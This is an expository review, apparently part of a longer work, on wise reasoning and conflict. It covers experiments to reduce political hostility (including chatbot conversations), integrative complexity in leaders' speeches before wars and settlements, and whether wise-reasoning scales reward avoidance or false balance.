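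*Tips For Conflict Resolution* (2024) describes a newer, then unpublished study that comes closer to real conflict. Participants in a laboratory talked with a partner who disagreed with them about a social or political issue. Those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with the conversation and more willing to meet the partner again. This was again a correlation, and some of those participants may just have had more agreeable partners.

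Intellectual humility, one component of wise reasoning, may partly explain why wise reasoning is linked to smaller gaps between people's attitudes toward their own group and the opposing group. PsyPost's *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization* (2025) reports that intellectual humility was associated with less polarization among Republicans, Democrats, Christians and atheists. If humility alone is enough to narrow these gaps, an exercise could be much shorter than five questions.

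The closest later test of the 2021 findings measured disagreement rather than dislike. In *Mind the gap*, Brienza, Dorfman and Bobocel gave 651 North Americans a news article about the gender pay gap in two preregistered surveys, then measured scepticism about the gap, from doubts that it matters to doubts that it exists, on a scale from 0 to 100. Men were more sceptical than women in both surveys (36 against 24, and 34 against 19). In the first, men who reasoned more wisely about the article were less sceptical, and the difference between men and women disappeared among the wisest reasoners. In the second, the same pattern was weaker and not quite statistically significant (*p* = .055).

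In the first survey, women who reasoned more wisely were *more* sceptical (*p* = .009), so the two sexes' opinions moved toward each other. The researchers did not predict this, and it did not recur in the second survey, so it may have been chance. They also suggest that wise reasoning may have led women to give less extreme responses. If so, it made some of them less inclined to accept a well-documented fact, and the smaller difference between the sexes was not entirely an improvement.

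No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the two experiments. If the true effect on the gap is about 2.2 degrees, as in Study 7, a replication would need roughly 1,350 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Study 7 had 238 people in its exercise group.

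## Attempts to reduce political hostility

The exercises that Brienza and colleagues tested in 2018 and 2020 combined several parts of wise reasoning and changed people's feelings only slightly. Other researchers have built interventions from one or two of those parts and tried them at different points in a conflict. Anna, who is campaigning for the new care home, could change how she thinks about the neighbours who oppose it, how she puts her case to them, or how they meet. Changing her thinking should make her less hostile, while changing how she speaks should make her neighbours less hostile to her, whatever she privately thinks of them.

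### Changing the thinker

Kross and Grossmann (2012) tested self-distancing shortly before the 2008 American presidential election. They asked people with strong liberal or conservative views to think about what would happen if their candidate lost. Some did this from their own position as Americans, and others imagined that they were living in Iceland. Those who imagined living in Iceland showed more intellectual humility and less one-sided political attitudes. They were also more willing to join a discussion group with members of both parties.

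If this effect is real, it probably has little to do with Iceland being far away, since Calderon and colleagues found that physical distance hardly changes how abstractly people think. The humility seems more likely to come from Icelanders having no side in an American election. Only a few dozen people took part, so the true effect may well be smaller. Agreeing to join a group also requires no effort until the first meeting.

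Arguing for the other side is a more demanding exercise. In an "ideological Turing test", people try to present their opponents' position so well that nobody can tell they don't hold it. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) compared writing with debating. Writing from the opposing side reduced animosity most at first. By the follow-up, typically one to four weeks later, that effect had weakened, and only people who had debated from the opposing side still showed a detectable reduction.

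How good or authentic people's arguments seemed did not predict how much their attitudes changed, so preparing a case may matter more than performing it well. The exercise also shifted people's positions on the issue, and these shifts lasted better than the drop in animosity. Anna might be glad to dislike her neighbours less, but not if it meant giving up a care home that the town needs.

### Changing the speaker

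*Using “Balanced Pragmatism” in Political Discussions Increases Cross-Partisan Respect* (Puryear and Gray, 2024) examines a way of presenting political views that combines two parts of wise reasoning. *Balance* means considering the concerns of several sides, and *pragmatism* means looking for a solution that would work in the circumstances. For example, Anna might write, "The home will raise taxes, and that's hard for people on a pension. I still think we need it, but we could start with twenty beds and cap the increase."

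The idea came from a series of videos in which politicians work through a dilemma. In one, a video has surfaced that shows a leading candidate for a government job criticising the president-elect's main policy. One politician first recommends dropping the candidate, but then considers that the candidate is also the president-elect's friend and suggests presenting the appointment as a sign of open-mindedness.

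In the first three studies, Democrats and Republicans watched these videos or saw the same two former members of Congress in other material. In the fourth, Democrats, Republicans and independents read short quotes from an invented politician. The table shows how much more people intended to respect a politician who used balanced pragmatism. In the first three studies, that politician was always from the opposing party.

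| Compared with | Difference in respect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Campaign advertisements | 0.35 (Study 1), 0.67 (Study 3) |
| Wikipedia biographies | 0.28, *p* = .064 (Study 1); 0.70 (Study 2) |
| Civil news interviews | 0.56 (Study 2); 0.19, *p* = .230 (Study 3) |
| Quotes about looking for the strongest argument | 0.58 (Study 4) |
| Quotes about being polite to everyone | 0.19, *p* = .045 (Study 4) |

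Balanced pragmatism therefore clearly outperformed advertising, but its advantage over ordinary courtesy is much less certain. It also did slightly worse than clips of the two politicians co-hosting an event about cooperation between the parties (5.36 against 5.80 out of 7, *p* = .014). The videos differed from the other material in many ways besides wisdom. In particular, viewers have less to disagree with in a staffing dilemma than in a speech about taxes.

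The strategy combines balance and pragmatism, and it is unclear which matters more. In Study 4, quotes that combined the two earned more respect than quotes with balance alone (*d* = 0.24), but not significantly more than quotes with pragmatism alone (*d* = 0.09). Study 5 had 505 people rate real posts by members of Congress, drawn from a pool of 120 that contained no attacks on the other party. For posts by opponents, perceived balance predicted respect better than perceived pragmatism did (standardised slopes of 0.32 and 0.20). The first five studies had 2,846 participants in total.

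Puryear and Gray found no sign that politicians lose support on their own side by using balanced pragmatism. People respected politicians from their own party at least as much when those politicians used it, and in the real posts, balance was associated with slightly more respect, even from allies.

The last three studies involved 671 ordinary citizens. One hundred Democrats who favoured gun control read four comments in Study 6. They respected a balanced supporter of gun rights more than one who gave logical arguments (*d* = 0.78). When asked whom they would most like to talk to about guns, 56 per cent chose the balanced gun-rights supporter and 32 per cent chose someone who agreed with them.

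But the balanced opponent also said they were open to gun laws that would realistically reduce violence, while the logical one argued that such laws would do little about mass shootings. The two comments differed in substance as well as style, and participants may have respected the balanced opponent more partly because they were relieved to hear a concession. The commenter who shared the participants' view also claimed that people on the other side did not understand the problem, which would put some readers off.

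In Study 7, 275 people wrote comments about immigration for a political opponent. Independent coders scored the comments from 0 to 6 for balanced pragmatism. People told to use balanced pragmatism averaged 2.21, compared with 0.74 for those told to write a logical argument. Compared with the logical-argument group, they found the task harder and did not expect to earn more respect.

Study 8 tested whether they were too pessimistic by showing comments from Study 7 to 296 new participants. Participants respected opponents who had written balanced comments more than those who had argued logically (*d* = 0.59), and saw them as more moral and intelligent. However, the researchers chose the best examples, which averaged 4.06. Most people who tried the technique wrote much less well, so Anna should expect a smaller benefit from her first attempt.

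Participants then chose one of the four authors to talk to:

| Author | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Own side, logical | 32.8% |
| Own side, balanced | 29.7% |
| Opponent, balanced | 24.7% |
| Opponent, logical | 12.8% |

Puryear and Gray's results suggest that balance roughly doubled an opponent's chances of being chosen as someone to talk to. Their conclusion that people were as willing to talk to a balanced opponent as to someone on their own side goes too far. The differences between the three most popular choices were not significant (*p* = .181), but this does not show that the choices were equally popular, and 62.5 per cent of participants still chose somebody from their own side.

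### Changing the encounter

People can prepare to meet political opponents by taking Perspectives, a self-paced online course based on psychological principles. In *The Online Educational Program ‘Perspectives’ Improves Affective Polarization*, Welker, Duong and colleagues first compared scores before and after the course in a dataset of 35,209 people. They also ran two randomised trials, which provide stronger evidence because the dataset had no comparison group. One trial had 341 government finance officers and the other had 775 college students.

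Across the three studies, people who took the course became less polarised and more intellectually humble. The researchers describe these effects as small to medium. The students also became slightly better at resolving conflicts, which is a useful result because few other interventions in this area try to teach a skill. However, the researchers developed the course themselves, so an independent trial would be worthwhile.

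Other researchers have brought opponents together to talk. According to *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, a discussion with someone from another party raised sympathy for that party's supporters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale (*d* = 0.43), compared with staying on a waiting list. It made people only slightly more comfortable having friends from that party (*d* = 0.17). The discussions helped less when the two people disagreed.

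A warm conversation with someone from the opposing party might reduce hostility because the person belongs to that party, or because they turn out to share one's opinion. These explanations are hard to separate because people from opposing parties usually disagree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a chatbot to separate them. They had 1,983 American adults choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it with the chatbot in up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

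The table shows feeling-thermometer ratings after the conversation, compared with the ratings of people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them. The average gap beforehand was 47.5. The two figures marked "about" were calculated by subtraction from the others.

| Chatbot | Warmth to own party | Warmth to other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −2.3 | about +0.8 | −3.1 |
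| Other party, agrees | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagrees | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

The gap shrank in all three groups, but for different reasons. An ally who disagreed mainly made people cooler towards their own party, while an opponent who agreed mainly made them warmer towards the other one. Most people would call only the second change a reduction in hostility. The effect of an opponent who disagreed is doubtful, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

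Participants' own opinions did not become more moderate or more extreme, but after talking to an agreeable opponent they saw the parties as 9.6 points closer together on a 100-point scale. This new perception was not necessarily more accurate. The researchers had invented the chatbot's position, so some people may have come to believe that the other party agreed with them when most of its supporters don't.

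The experiment also had no group that skipped the conversation. Some of the differences could therefore have arisen because four exchanges with a like-minded ally made the comparison group more partisan.

These results suggest caution about balanced pragmatism. If people warm to opponents who agree with them but much less to opponents who disagree, then a speaker who concedes part of the argument may earn respect for the concession rather than for being balanced. To test this, researchers would have to hold the speaker's policy constant and vary only whether the speaker acknowledged the other side's concerns.

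People who had the conversations that helped were also less satisfied than people who talked to an agreeable ally, by 0.28 points out of 5 if an opponent agreed with them and by 0.80 points if an ally disagreed. They were less willing to have more such discussions, so few would probably seek them out.

### How quickly the effects fade

Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks later and found no significant differences in warmth. The only effect that remained was that people whose ally had disagreed saw their party as further from their own views. The first survey's margins of error were nearly 2 points either way, so the second survey could have missed a small effect on warmth, but not one near the original 5 points.

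Attempts to reduce political hostility usually have small, short-lived effects. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), political scientists Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies, including corrections of false beliefs about the other party, conversations with opponents, and calls for civility from party leaders. The average treatment improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. Partisan animosity rose by 7 per cent between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone.

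The three researchers then tested two remedies. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave each person several treatments in one sitting. In another, with over 5,000, they repeated treatments over time. Neither approach made the reductions substantially larger or longer-lasting.

Simple arithmetic shows why boosters face such a hard task. If a treatment adds 5.4 points and three quarters of any improvement fades each week, 1.4 points remain after one week and 0.3 after two. Suppose people repeat the treatment every week and it always works as well as it did the first time. The improvement just after a session then levels off at

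5.4 / (1 − 0.25) = 7.2 points

The effect falls back to 1.8 points before the next session. Even after years of weekly treatment, the peak would therefore be less than 2 points higher than on the first day. For a lasting change, the effect would have to fade more slowly, and repetition alone does not slow the fading.

There are some exceptions to the average. Besides the people who debated from the other side, participants in one experiment who received three brief treatments over a week were still less hostile a month later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of the warmth toward Republicans added by the policy conversation had gone a week later. When the researchers pooled this experiment with another follow-up,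 a small effect remained (*d* = 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.23), and it was larger among the more extreme half of partisans (*d* = 0.26). The pooled analysis was exploratory, but extreme partisans are the people such treatments most need to reach.

The effects of human conversation do not reliably last longer. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes an experiment in which people from opposing parties talked about their perfect day. Polarisation immediately fell by as much as it had risen over about two decades, but the effect disappeared within three months. Dartmouth reports that Holliday and colleagues still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, though they say it is hard to scale. They want schools to teach it, and politicians and the media to stop gaining from outrage. Their experiments show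 the limits of brief treatments but did not test either proposal.

### From feelings to conduct

Nearly all these results concern feelings, not how people treat their opponents or the rules of democracy. One of the most effective treatments was a brewery's video in which strangers with opposing views build a bar together, learn of their disagreement and stay to talk over a beer. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* notes that the video considerably reduced animosity in earlier research (*d* = −0.53) without substantially changing antidemocratic attitudes. According to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab, several treatments all reduced affective polarisation, but none significantly reduced support for antidemocratic acts or political violence.

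Puryear and Gray also mostly measured what people said they would do. Participants rated how respectful they would be in a conversation that never took place. Seeing one balanced politician did little to reduce intolerance of opponents in general.

The best evidence about conduct comes from what people wrote during the experiments. In Study 7, people told to be balanced and pragmatic wrote comments that coders rated as more respectful than those by people told to argue logically (3.79 against 2.87 out of 6, *d* = 0.78). In the chatbot experiment, people responded most fully to an opponent who disagreed with them, though they enjoyed it less than talking to an agreeable ally. Neither study tested whether people behaved differently the next day.

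For some purposes, the effects may not need to last. If Anna's town holds a meeting about the care home, the chair could ask every speaker to begin with one concern from the other side and end with a proposal that might work. The instruction would only have to improve what people say for one evening, and the chair could repeat it at the next meeting. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real local dispute, where researchers could record who interrupts, who comes back and whether the two sides reach a decision.

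## Complex thinking by political leaders in crises

Because heads of government do not fill in questionnaires about how they reasoned during a crisis, psychologists score their speeches, letters and diplomatic messages for *integrative complexity*, the degree to which a text recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. This is the closest substitute for a wise-reasoning score that researchers can get from leaders' own words.

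### Scoring a paragraph from 1 to 7

The score depends on *differentiation* and *integration*. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint, or more than one dimension of a problem. Integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off or finding a solution that combines them.

*Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes a scale for scoring paragraphs from 1 to 7. A paragraph with neither differentiation nor integration scores 1, one with only differentiation scores 3, and one with differentiation and some integration scores 5. A score of 7 requires a general principle that explains how the parts affect one another. Coders give 2, 4 or 6 when a paragraph only hints at the next level.

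Suppose a country plans to dam a river that also waters its neighbour's farms. Here are three statements that the neighbour's president might make:

| Invented statement | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The dam would steal our water. Everyone agrees that it must be stopped, and there is nothing to discuss." | 1 | One viewpoint, no qualification |
| "Our farmers need that water in summer. On the other hand, towns upstream have no reliable electricity, and it is reasonable for them to want it." | 3 | Two legitimate viewpoints, not connected |
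| "We need water in summer and they need power in winter. If they release more water in July, they will have less power in January, but we can sell them ours. Both countries would then get what they need most." | 5 | Two viewpoints combined in one solution |

Researchers usually average the scores of at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each leader and period. As far as possible, they remove clues to the author and date and shuffle the paragraphs before coders see them (Suedfeld, 2010, *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*). Coders must first show that their scores closely match an expert's. Words like "absolutely" may suggest a low score, but coders have to judge the structure of the whole paragraph.

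The second statement shows perspective-taking, and the third adds a search for a settlement that serves both sides, so the measure overlaps with two components of wise reasoning. Integrative complexity also varies with the situation, as wise reasoning does. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 around the battle of Antietam in 1862 but only 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was much weaker. His score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender.

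However, the score does not measure humility, concern for other people's interests, or whether the view is right. The president could also say, "If we bomb the dam now, we will lose our allies. If we wait until it is full, the flood will reach our own villages. We should therefore negotiate until spring, to keep our allies, and strike before the snow melts." This statement might well earn a 5 because it connects two considerations in one plan, but it shows no concern for anyone upstream.

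Complex thinkers are not necessarily modest either. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock mention that people's usual level of complexity correlates moderately with both narcissism and antagonism. They add that the ratings came from a gruelling weekend of tests, which may have annoyed the more complex participants.

### Before war and before a settlement

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises. Complexity was significantly lower in the two that ended in war. The table combines their results with the later summary by Suedfeld and colleagues:

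| Crisis | Outcome | Complexity as the crisis reached its climax |
|---|---|---|
| Agadir, 1911 (France and Germany over Morocco) | Settled | Steady or rising |
| July 1914 | First World War | Fell |
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Settled | Steady or rising |
| Korea, 1950 | War | Fell |
| Cuban missiles, 1962 | Settled | Rose |

The comparison between 1914 and 1962 is striking because both crises could have led to catastrophe, but five crises are a very small sample. If complexity fell in two of the five for reasons unrelated to war, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that those were the two that ended in war. Analyzing hundreds of messages would not solve this problem, because messages from the same crisis are not independent evidence about how crises end.

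Other cases point the same way. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) found that Israeli and Arab speeches at the United Nations became simpler in the months before major Middle East wars. *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) studied nine international crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' complexity fell between three months and two to four weeks before the attack. The target countries' complexity rose until about a week before, then dropped to the attackers' level on the day the attack came.

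Suedfeld and Bluck suggest that a drop in an opponent's complexity may help predict an attack. That depends on how often complexity drops when no attack follows, but the nine crises they studied all ended in attacks, so they provide no data on this. If an attack followed 2 of every 100 tense periods, and complexity dropped before both attacks but also in a tenth of the other periods, about 10 of the 12 or so warnings would be false.

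Leaders' thinking can become less complex without war following. The complexity of American and Soviet leaders' thinking fell in the months before two major crises over Berlin, then rose during the crises, and neither led to war. Canadian prime ministers' thinking also became less complex when they imposed one-sided solutions to domestic disputes. An intelligence analyst could therefore reasonably treat a drop in complexity as a reason to look more closely, but not as a forecast of war.

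### Why a drop may be a sign and not a cause

If Anna has already booked the care home, she has little reason to keep discussing morning carers with Tom. Her messages would probably become simpler because she had made up her mind. Persuading her to write more balanced ones would not cancel the booking. Similarly, leaders' language may become simpler because they have already decided to fight and stopped weighing alternatives.

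Leaders may also simplify their language on purpose, to show an opponent that they will not give way. This is less likely before a surprise attack, when sounding reasonable would be more useful, but Suedfeld and colleagues point out that attackers' language became simpler then too.

Another explanation is stress, in which case falling complexity could contribute to war. In Suedfeld's *cognitive manager model*, people put as much complex thought into a problem as its importance and their resources justify. Complexity rises when a hard problem appears, but falls if the problem lasts long enough to exhaust them. They may then choose a simple option, such as attacking, to escape the strain. Complexity also fell during social upheaval in texts by novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association, which supports the stress explanation because none of them were deciding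 whether to go to war.

The Cuban crisis fits this model in part. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1995) reports that Kennedy administration officials remained moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. Within Kennedy's inner circle, complexity rose while members weighed solutions and fell as options closed off, which complicates the simple picture of rising complexity in 1962. Hawks and doves did not differ, but John and Robert Kennedy did not show the late drop. Suedfeld and colleagues say that the brothers alone in the group knew of a secret agreement to trade Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. Their sustained complexity may therefore have been a result of knowing a way out rather than the reason they found one.

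Bradford Morrison, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, tested the link on many more crises in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023). Leaders who showed less complex thinking responded in more extreme ways, but this link was no longer significant after Morrison controlled for how serious the threat was and whether violence had triggered the crisis. An armed attack, for example, may make leaders both speak more simply and retaliate more forcefully.

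In a later dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), Morrison used texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders from the nineteenth century onwards to test two opposing ideas. Leaders who think in more complex ways might avoid violence because they are better at solving problems with their opponents, or leaders who think more simply might avoid it because their resolve deters aggression. Lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours the first idea. But it did not significantly predict who started the violence or who succeeded in the crisis. If simple thinking makes leaders choose war, it should most obviously predict who starts the violence.

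### Slavery, Germany and India

Even if complexity helps leaders avoid war, it may not help them judge when to compromise. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) studied the American debate over slavery before the Civil War. As Suedfeld and colleagues summarise the results, the most complex reasoning came from moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union. Radical abolitionists and supporters of slavery both reasoned more simply.

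The abolitionists therefore scored similarly to the defenders of slavery. The score does not measure whether someone wanted to free people or own them. Most people today side with the abolitionists, who were willing to risk a civil war or the end of the Union.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led this research, explains such patterns by *value pluralism*. People think in more complex ways when two values matter about equally to them and they cannot fully satisfy both. Moderates had to weigh opposition to slavery against preserving the Union, while abolitionists had one overriding aim. In another study, Tetlock (1984) scored confidential interviews that Robert Putnam had conducted with British members of Parliament. Moderates again showed more complexity than those at the extremes, so the pattern is not limited to public speeches. A high score may mean that someone feels torn, which is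 admirable only if both values deserve that much weight.

Tetlock and Tyler (1996) examined Winston Churchill's part in two British debates of the 1930s, over Nazi Germany and over self-government for India. Churchill took a simpler position than his opponents in both. He argued that Germany was a gangster state that understood only force. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, took a more complex approach. He tried to combine deterrence with reassurance that Britain understood Germany's legitimate security concerns, but Hitler outmanoeuvred him at Munich in 1938.

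Churchill's firmness looks much worse in the debate over India, where he opposed self-government. *Winston 'Hanging Hairy from a Branch'*, a thesis on his reputation, describes a common portrait of him as farsighted about the war but irrational about India. He therefore argued in the same simple way when his judgment was good and when it was bad, so a listener in 1935 could not have told the two apart by that simplicity alone.

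Churchill and the abolitionists were also outsiders attacking those in power. Churchill held no government office for most of the 1930s, so he could criticise policy without having to make it work. Suedfeld and colleagues report that critics of a policy generally speak more simply than those who have to defend it. Some of the difference in complexity may therefore reflect people's positions rather than their ability to think.

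Complexity may still help with questions of fact. In forecasting tournaments, people predict events and explain their reasons, and researchers later check who was right. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which *dialectical complexity*, which reflects how far a text considers different viewpoints, was among the strongest predictors of a forecaster's accuracy. The slavery debate fits this finding, since the moderates correctly predicted that the abolitionists' demands could lead to massive bloodshed. But that prediction did not settle whether ending slavery was worth the bloodshed.

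### What old speeches can support

Historical research can only use crises that happened and texts that survived. Researchers also tend to pick famous crises, whose endings they already know. Suedfeld and his students did most of the early studies, according to his own review, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010).

Complexity also changed together with other features of language. *War Motives*, a set of slides on nine pairs of crises, reports more language about power and less about friendly relations in crises that led to war. The balance shifted towards power during July 1914 and away from it during the Cuban crisis. Since complexity was also lower in the crises that led to war, it is hard to tell which of these features matters, or whether all of them reflect how hostile the two sides had become.

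Researchers who score public rhetoric also can't be sure they are measuring the leader's own thinking. A speechwriter may have drafted the text, or the leader may have chosen its tone for the audience. Suedfeld and colleagues argue that leaders usually edit important speeches or hire people who think as they do. They also list five comparisons of public and private statements. Two found the difference expected if leaders simplify their public statements for effect, and three, including the Churchill study, did not. Public texts are therefore useful but imperfect evidence of private thought.

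This evidence reasonably supports the claim that leaders' language often becomes simpler when they turn to force. It does not show that a particular leader is unwise, or that training leaders to think in more complex ways would prevent wars.

### Scoring by computer

Automated scoring would let researchers study thousands of texts instead of a few famous crises. But according to the scoring manual, texts cannot be scored by counting words. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) quotes this warning before presenting a machine-learning scorer. Suedfeld's early test of a program that counts words such as "possibly" and "certainly" supported the warning. The test used statements by Georgia's president before and during the 2008 war with Russia. Human scores closely followed the rise and fall in tension, but the program's scores did not.

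AutoIC, the program Morrison used for the dissertation, does better. It has a dictionary of more than 3,500 words and phrases and, like human coders, gives scores above 3 only when it finds signs of integration. In its original validation, its scores correlated with those of expert coders at .46 for single paragraphs and .82 for whole documents. It is therefore useful for comparing large collections of speeches but unreliable for scoring one paragraph in an urgent message.

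Large language models might do better still, since they can use context. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) notes evidence that they classify the topics, sentiment and ideology of political texts nearly as accurately as human coders. Nobody seems to have published a similar validation for integrative complexity in leaders' speeches.

A reliable scorer would allow a fairer test. Researchers could score every government in a tense dispute each week, including in disputes that later subside, and publish the scores before anyone knows the outcome. They could then count the false alarms and check whether complexity predicts an attack any better than troop movements and open threats do.

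## Whether wise reasoning is conflict avoidance or false balance

One possible objection to wise reasoning is that it is just conflict avoidance. Another is that it encourages *false balance*, which means treating two positions as equally supported when the evidence or the moral case favours one. The data suggest that people who score high on wise reasoning do not generally avoid conflict, though on some questions people do earn points for giving way. Whether high scorers are prone to false balance is unknown, because researchers have barely tested it. Abolitionists and defenders of slavery got similar scores for integrative complexity, although only one side was right. Measures of wise reasoning may have the same weakness, because people earn points for considering the other side and looking for a settlement whatever the conflict is about.

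### Two people and one orange

A person can escape a fight by changing the subject, giving in or splitting the difference, but the results differ. The *dual-concern model*, which negotiation researchers have used in various forms since the 1960s, separates these responses by how much a person cares about their own interests and about the other person's. Suppose Anna and Tom both want the last orange, Anna for the juice and Tom for the peel, which he needs for a cake. The table shows Anna's options, where 10 points means a person gets everything they want.

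| Response | Concern for own interests | Concern for the other's | What happens | Anna | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Nobody mentions the orange, and it goes mouldy | 0 | 0 |
| Yielding | Low | High | Tom takes it | 0 | 10 |
| Compromising | Medium | Medium | They cut it in half | 5 | 5 |
| Contending | High | Low | Anna takes it | 10 | 0 |
| Integrating | High | High | Tom grates the peel and Anna squeezes the rest | 10 | 10 |

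Cutting the orange in half wastes half the peel and half the juice, even though it looks fair. To do better, Anna has to ask what Tom wants the orange for. She also has to stand up for herself a little, because if she gave in at once, neither would find out that she only needed the juice. Integration is not always possible. If both wanted juice, they could not get more than 10 points between them.

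The model leaves out who owns the orange. If Tom had taken it from Anna's shopping bag, 5 points each would be a poor result for her, even if it looked balanced. Anna can care about Tom's interests without accepting his claim to the orange, and much of the argument about false balance depends on this distinction.

### What the compromise items reward

Five of the 21 SWIS items concern compromise and resolution. Here is how they fit the model:

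| Item | Responses that would earn points |
|---|---|
| "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" | Compromising, integrating |
| "searched for a solution that could result in both of us being satisfied" | Mainly integrating |
| "Considered first whether a compromise was possible in resolving the situation" | Compromising, or considering it and deciding against it |
| "Viewed it as very important that we resolve the situation" | Anything meant to end the quarrel, including yielding |
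| "Tried to anticipate how the conflict might be resolved" | Almost anything except refusing to think about it |

None of these items gives a higher score for avoiding conflict, and someone who never raised the subject would probably score low on most of them. When Brienza and colleagues asked participants which of seven things they had done during the conflict they recalled, higher scorers were slightly less likely to have disengaged from the other person or the situation (−.11) and more likely to have looked for impartial advice (.17). High scorers are not simply agreeable people either, since the correlation between SWIS scores and agreeableness among 220 participants was only .12, just short of statistical significance.

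Grossmann and Kross also suggest, from indirect evidence, that coping style and wise reasoning may be separate. They cite earlier research in which older adults preferred passive, avoidant ways of coping with emotionally charged problems more than younger adults did. In their own third experiment, however, older and younger adults reasoned about equally wisely. The comparison is loose because nobody measured coping style and wise reasoning in the same people.

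Wise reasoning is therefore not the same as avoiding conflict. But the objection can take a more careful form, which concerns conflicts where looking for a compromise is itself a mistake:

1. The scales give people points for seeking compromise.
2. In some conflicts, people should fight or leave instead.
3. People with good judgment recognise these conflicts and act accordingly.
4. The scales therefore sometimes give lower scores to people with better judgment.

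Suppose a builder takes deposits from Anna and her neighbour and never comes back. Both average 3.5 on the other four components of the SWIS. Anna refuses to negotiate and goes to court, so she scores 1 for compromise. Her neighbour keeps proposing new deals and scores 5. Their overall scores are

Anna: (4 × 3.5 + 1) / 5 = 3.0

Neighbour: (4 × 3.5 + 5) / 5 = 3.8

The difference is slightly more than one standard deviation, and it favours the person whom the builder is more likely to cheat again.

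A defender of the scale could say that Anna should have considered a compromise before rejecting it, and that she would have earned points for doing so. This defense works for the item that begins "Considered first", but not for the one about trying one's best to accommodate both people. Anna could think carefully about the builder's side and still decide that he deserves no accommodation.

Compromise is probably sensible in most of the one-off disagreements that the SWIS covers, so the scale may rarely give good judgment a low score. That risk is greater if a court or counselling service uses the scale to assess people whose opponents are dishonest or violent.

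### The wording of the infidelity questions

The infidelity experiments on Solomon's paradox raise a more specific problem. In the first, Grossmann and Kross measured the search for compromise by asking students how important it was for them to try to find one. In the second, they added a statement that people in this situation ought to "put the well-being of the relationship over their personal interests". They averaged responses to the two items, which correlated at .42, and used the average as one of the four parts of the wise-reasoning score.

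The added statement is closer to yielding than to compromising, since it requires the betrayed person to set aside their own interests and nothing of the partner who cheated. A student might answer, "I'd want to know how long it had been going on. I can see that she was lonely, and I'm still leaving her." This student admits to missing information and considers the other person's view, but would probably lose points on both compromise questions. Yet leaving is one of the three legitimate responses to a bad situation in Sternberg's balance theory of wisdom.

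The third experiment, about betrayal by a friend or relative, used two other statements. One again put other people's well-being above one's own interests. The other, "it is important to recognize the interests of different people involved", was much better. The person answering is one of the people involved, so someone who protects their own interests can agree with it.

The wording does not explain away Solomon's paradox. The gap between reasoning about oneself and about a friend appeared in the first experiment, before the researchers added the statement about the relationship. In the second experiment, they found largely consistent results across the components. But the wording does affect how the gap should be interpreted. People who recommend compromise to a friend don't have to live with the unfaithful partner afterwards, so some of their apparent wisdom may just be a greater willingness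 to let somebody else make the sacrifice.

### Three lopsided conflicts

The false-balance objection concerns how much weight people give each side after considering both. Considering a claim helps people find out how strong it is, and they may find that it is very weak. The SWIS measures whether people considered the other side, but not how much weight they gave it.

Its humility items also cover whether people double-checked that their own opinion "might be incorrect" and that the other person's opinions "might be correct", but never the reverse. This emphasis is a sensible correction for most people, who tend to favour themselves, but a bad one for somebody who already doubts herself too much.

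*A dispute about facts.* Anna and Tom's mother tells Tom that she takes her blood-pressure tablet every day. Anna finds 26 tablets in a box of 28 that the pharmacy supplied four weeks ago. Suppose Anna begins with even odds, and that this count is 50 times as likely if their mother has been skipping tablets. Then

odds that she skips them = 1 × 50 = 50 to 1

This is a probability of about 98 per cent. Anna then takes Tom's view seriously and realises that there may be a second box in the bathroom. She decides that the count is only 20 times as likely if their mother has been skipping tablets, and the probability falls to about 95 per cent. Intellectual humility has lowered her confidence by three percentage points, while false balance would have returned it to 50 per cent. A compromise would make even less sense, since neither of them has any reason to believe that their mother takes half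 her tablets.

Wise reasoning passes this test if it leads Anna to look in the bathroom. But she could give the same answers on the SWIS whether she ended up at 95 per cent or 50 per cent. The closest real evidence is that women who reasoned more wisely were more sceptical about the gender pay gap. That is what false balance would look like, but it appeared in only one of the two surveys.

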